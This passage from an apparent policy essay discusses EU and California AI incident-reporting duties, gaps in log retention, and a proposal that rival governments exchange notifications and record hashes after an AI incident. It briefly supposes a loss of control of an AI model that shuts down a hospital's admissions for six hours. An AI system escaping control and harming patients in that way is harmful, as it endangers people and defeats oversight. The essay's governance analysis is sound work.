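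A separate duty to report serious incidents covers high-risk systems, such as some of those used in medicine. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but that the EU has postponed the main requirements for these systems until December 2027 and August 2028. The postponed requirements include keeping logs for at least six months, so companies must already report incidents but don't yet have to keep this evidence. Even when the logging rules apply, they won't specify which details of an agent's work a company has to record, and six months may be too short if an attacker works slowly.

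California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody is hurt or killed, so six hours without admissions might not qualify.

None of these duties gives a rival government a right to see anything. The EU can exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have agreed on how to protect it, and California can pass reports to the federal government. A joint inquiry could get a useful summary this way, but it would still have to ask the company for transcripts.

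### Why not start with notification alone?

There is a strong case for the two governments agreeing only to warn each other. Warnings would require as little of either side as the missile-launch notices, which have apparently continued through the war in Ukraine. If the governments insisted on joint analysis from the start, they might argue about access for years and have no channel when the hospital's computers failed.

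But a warning without evidence reassures hardly anyone, as in the earlier example of the power grid. And by the time the governments decided they wanted a joint inquiry after all, the company might have deleted its logs and the hospital might have wiped its machines.

Requiring both sides to preserve their records after each notification, and to exchange hashes of them within a day, would answer most of this objection. This would take very little effort, reveal almost nothing, and not commit either government to letting anyone in. If they later decided to allow an investigation, the records should still exist, which ICAO could not count on in 1983.
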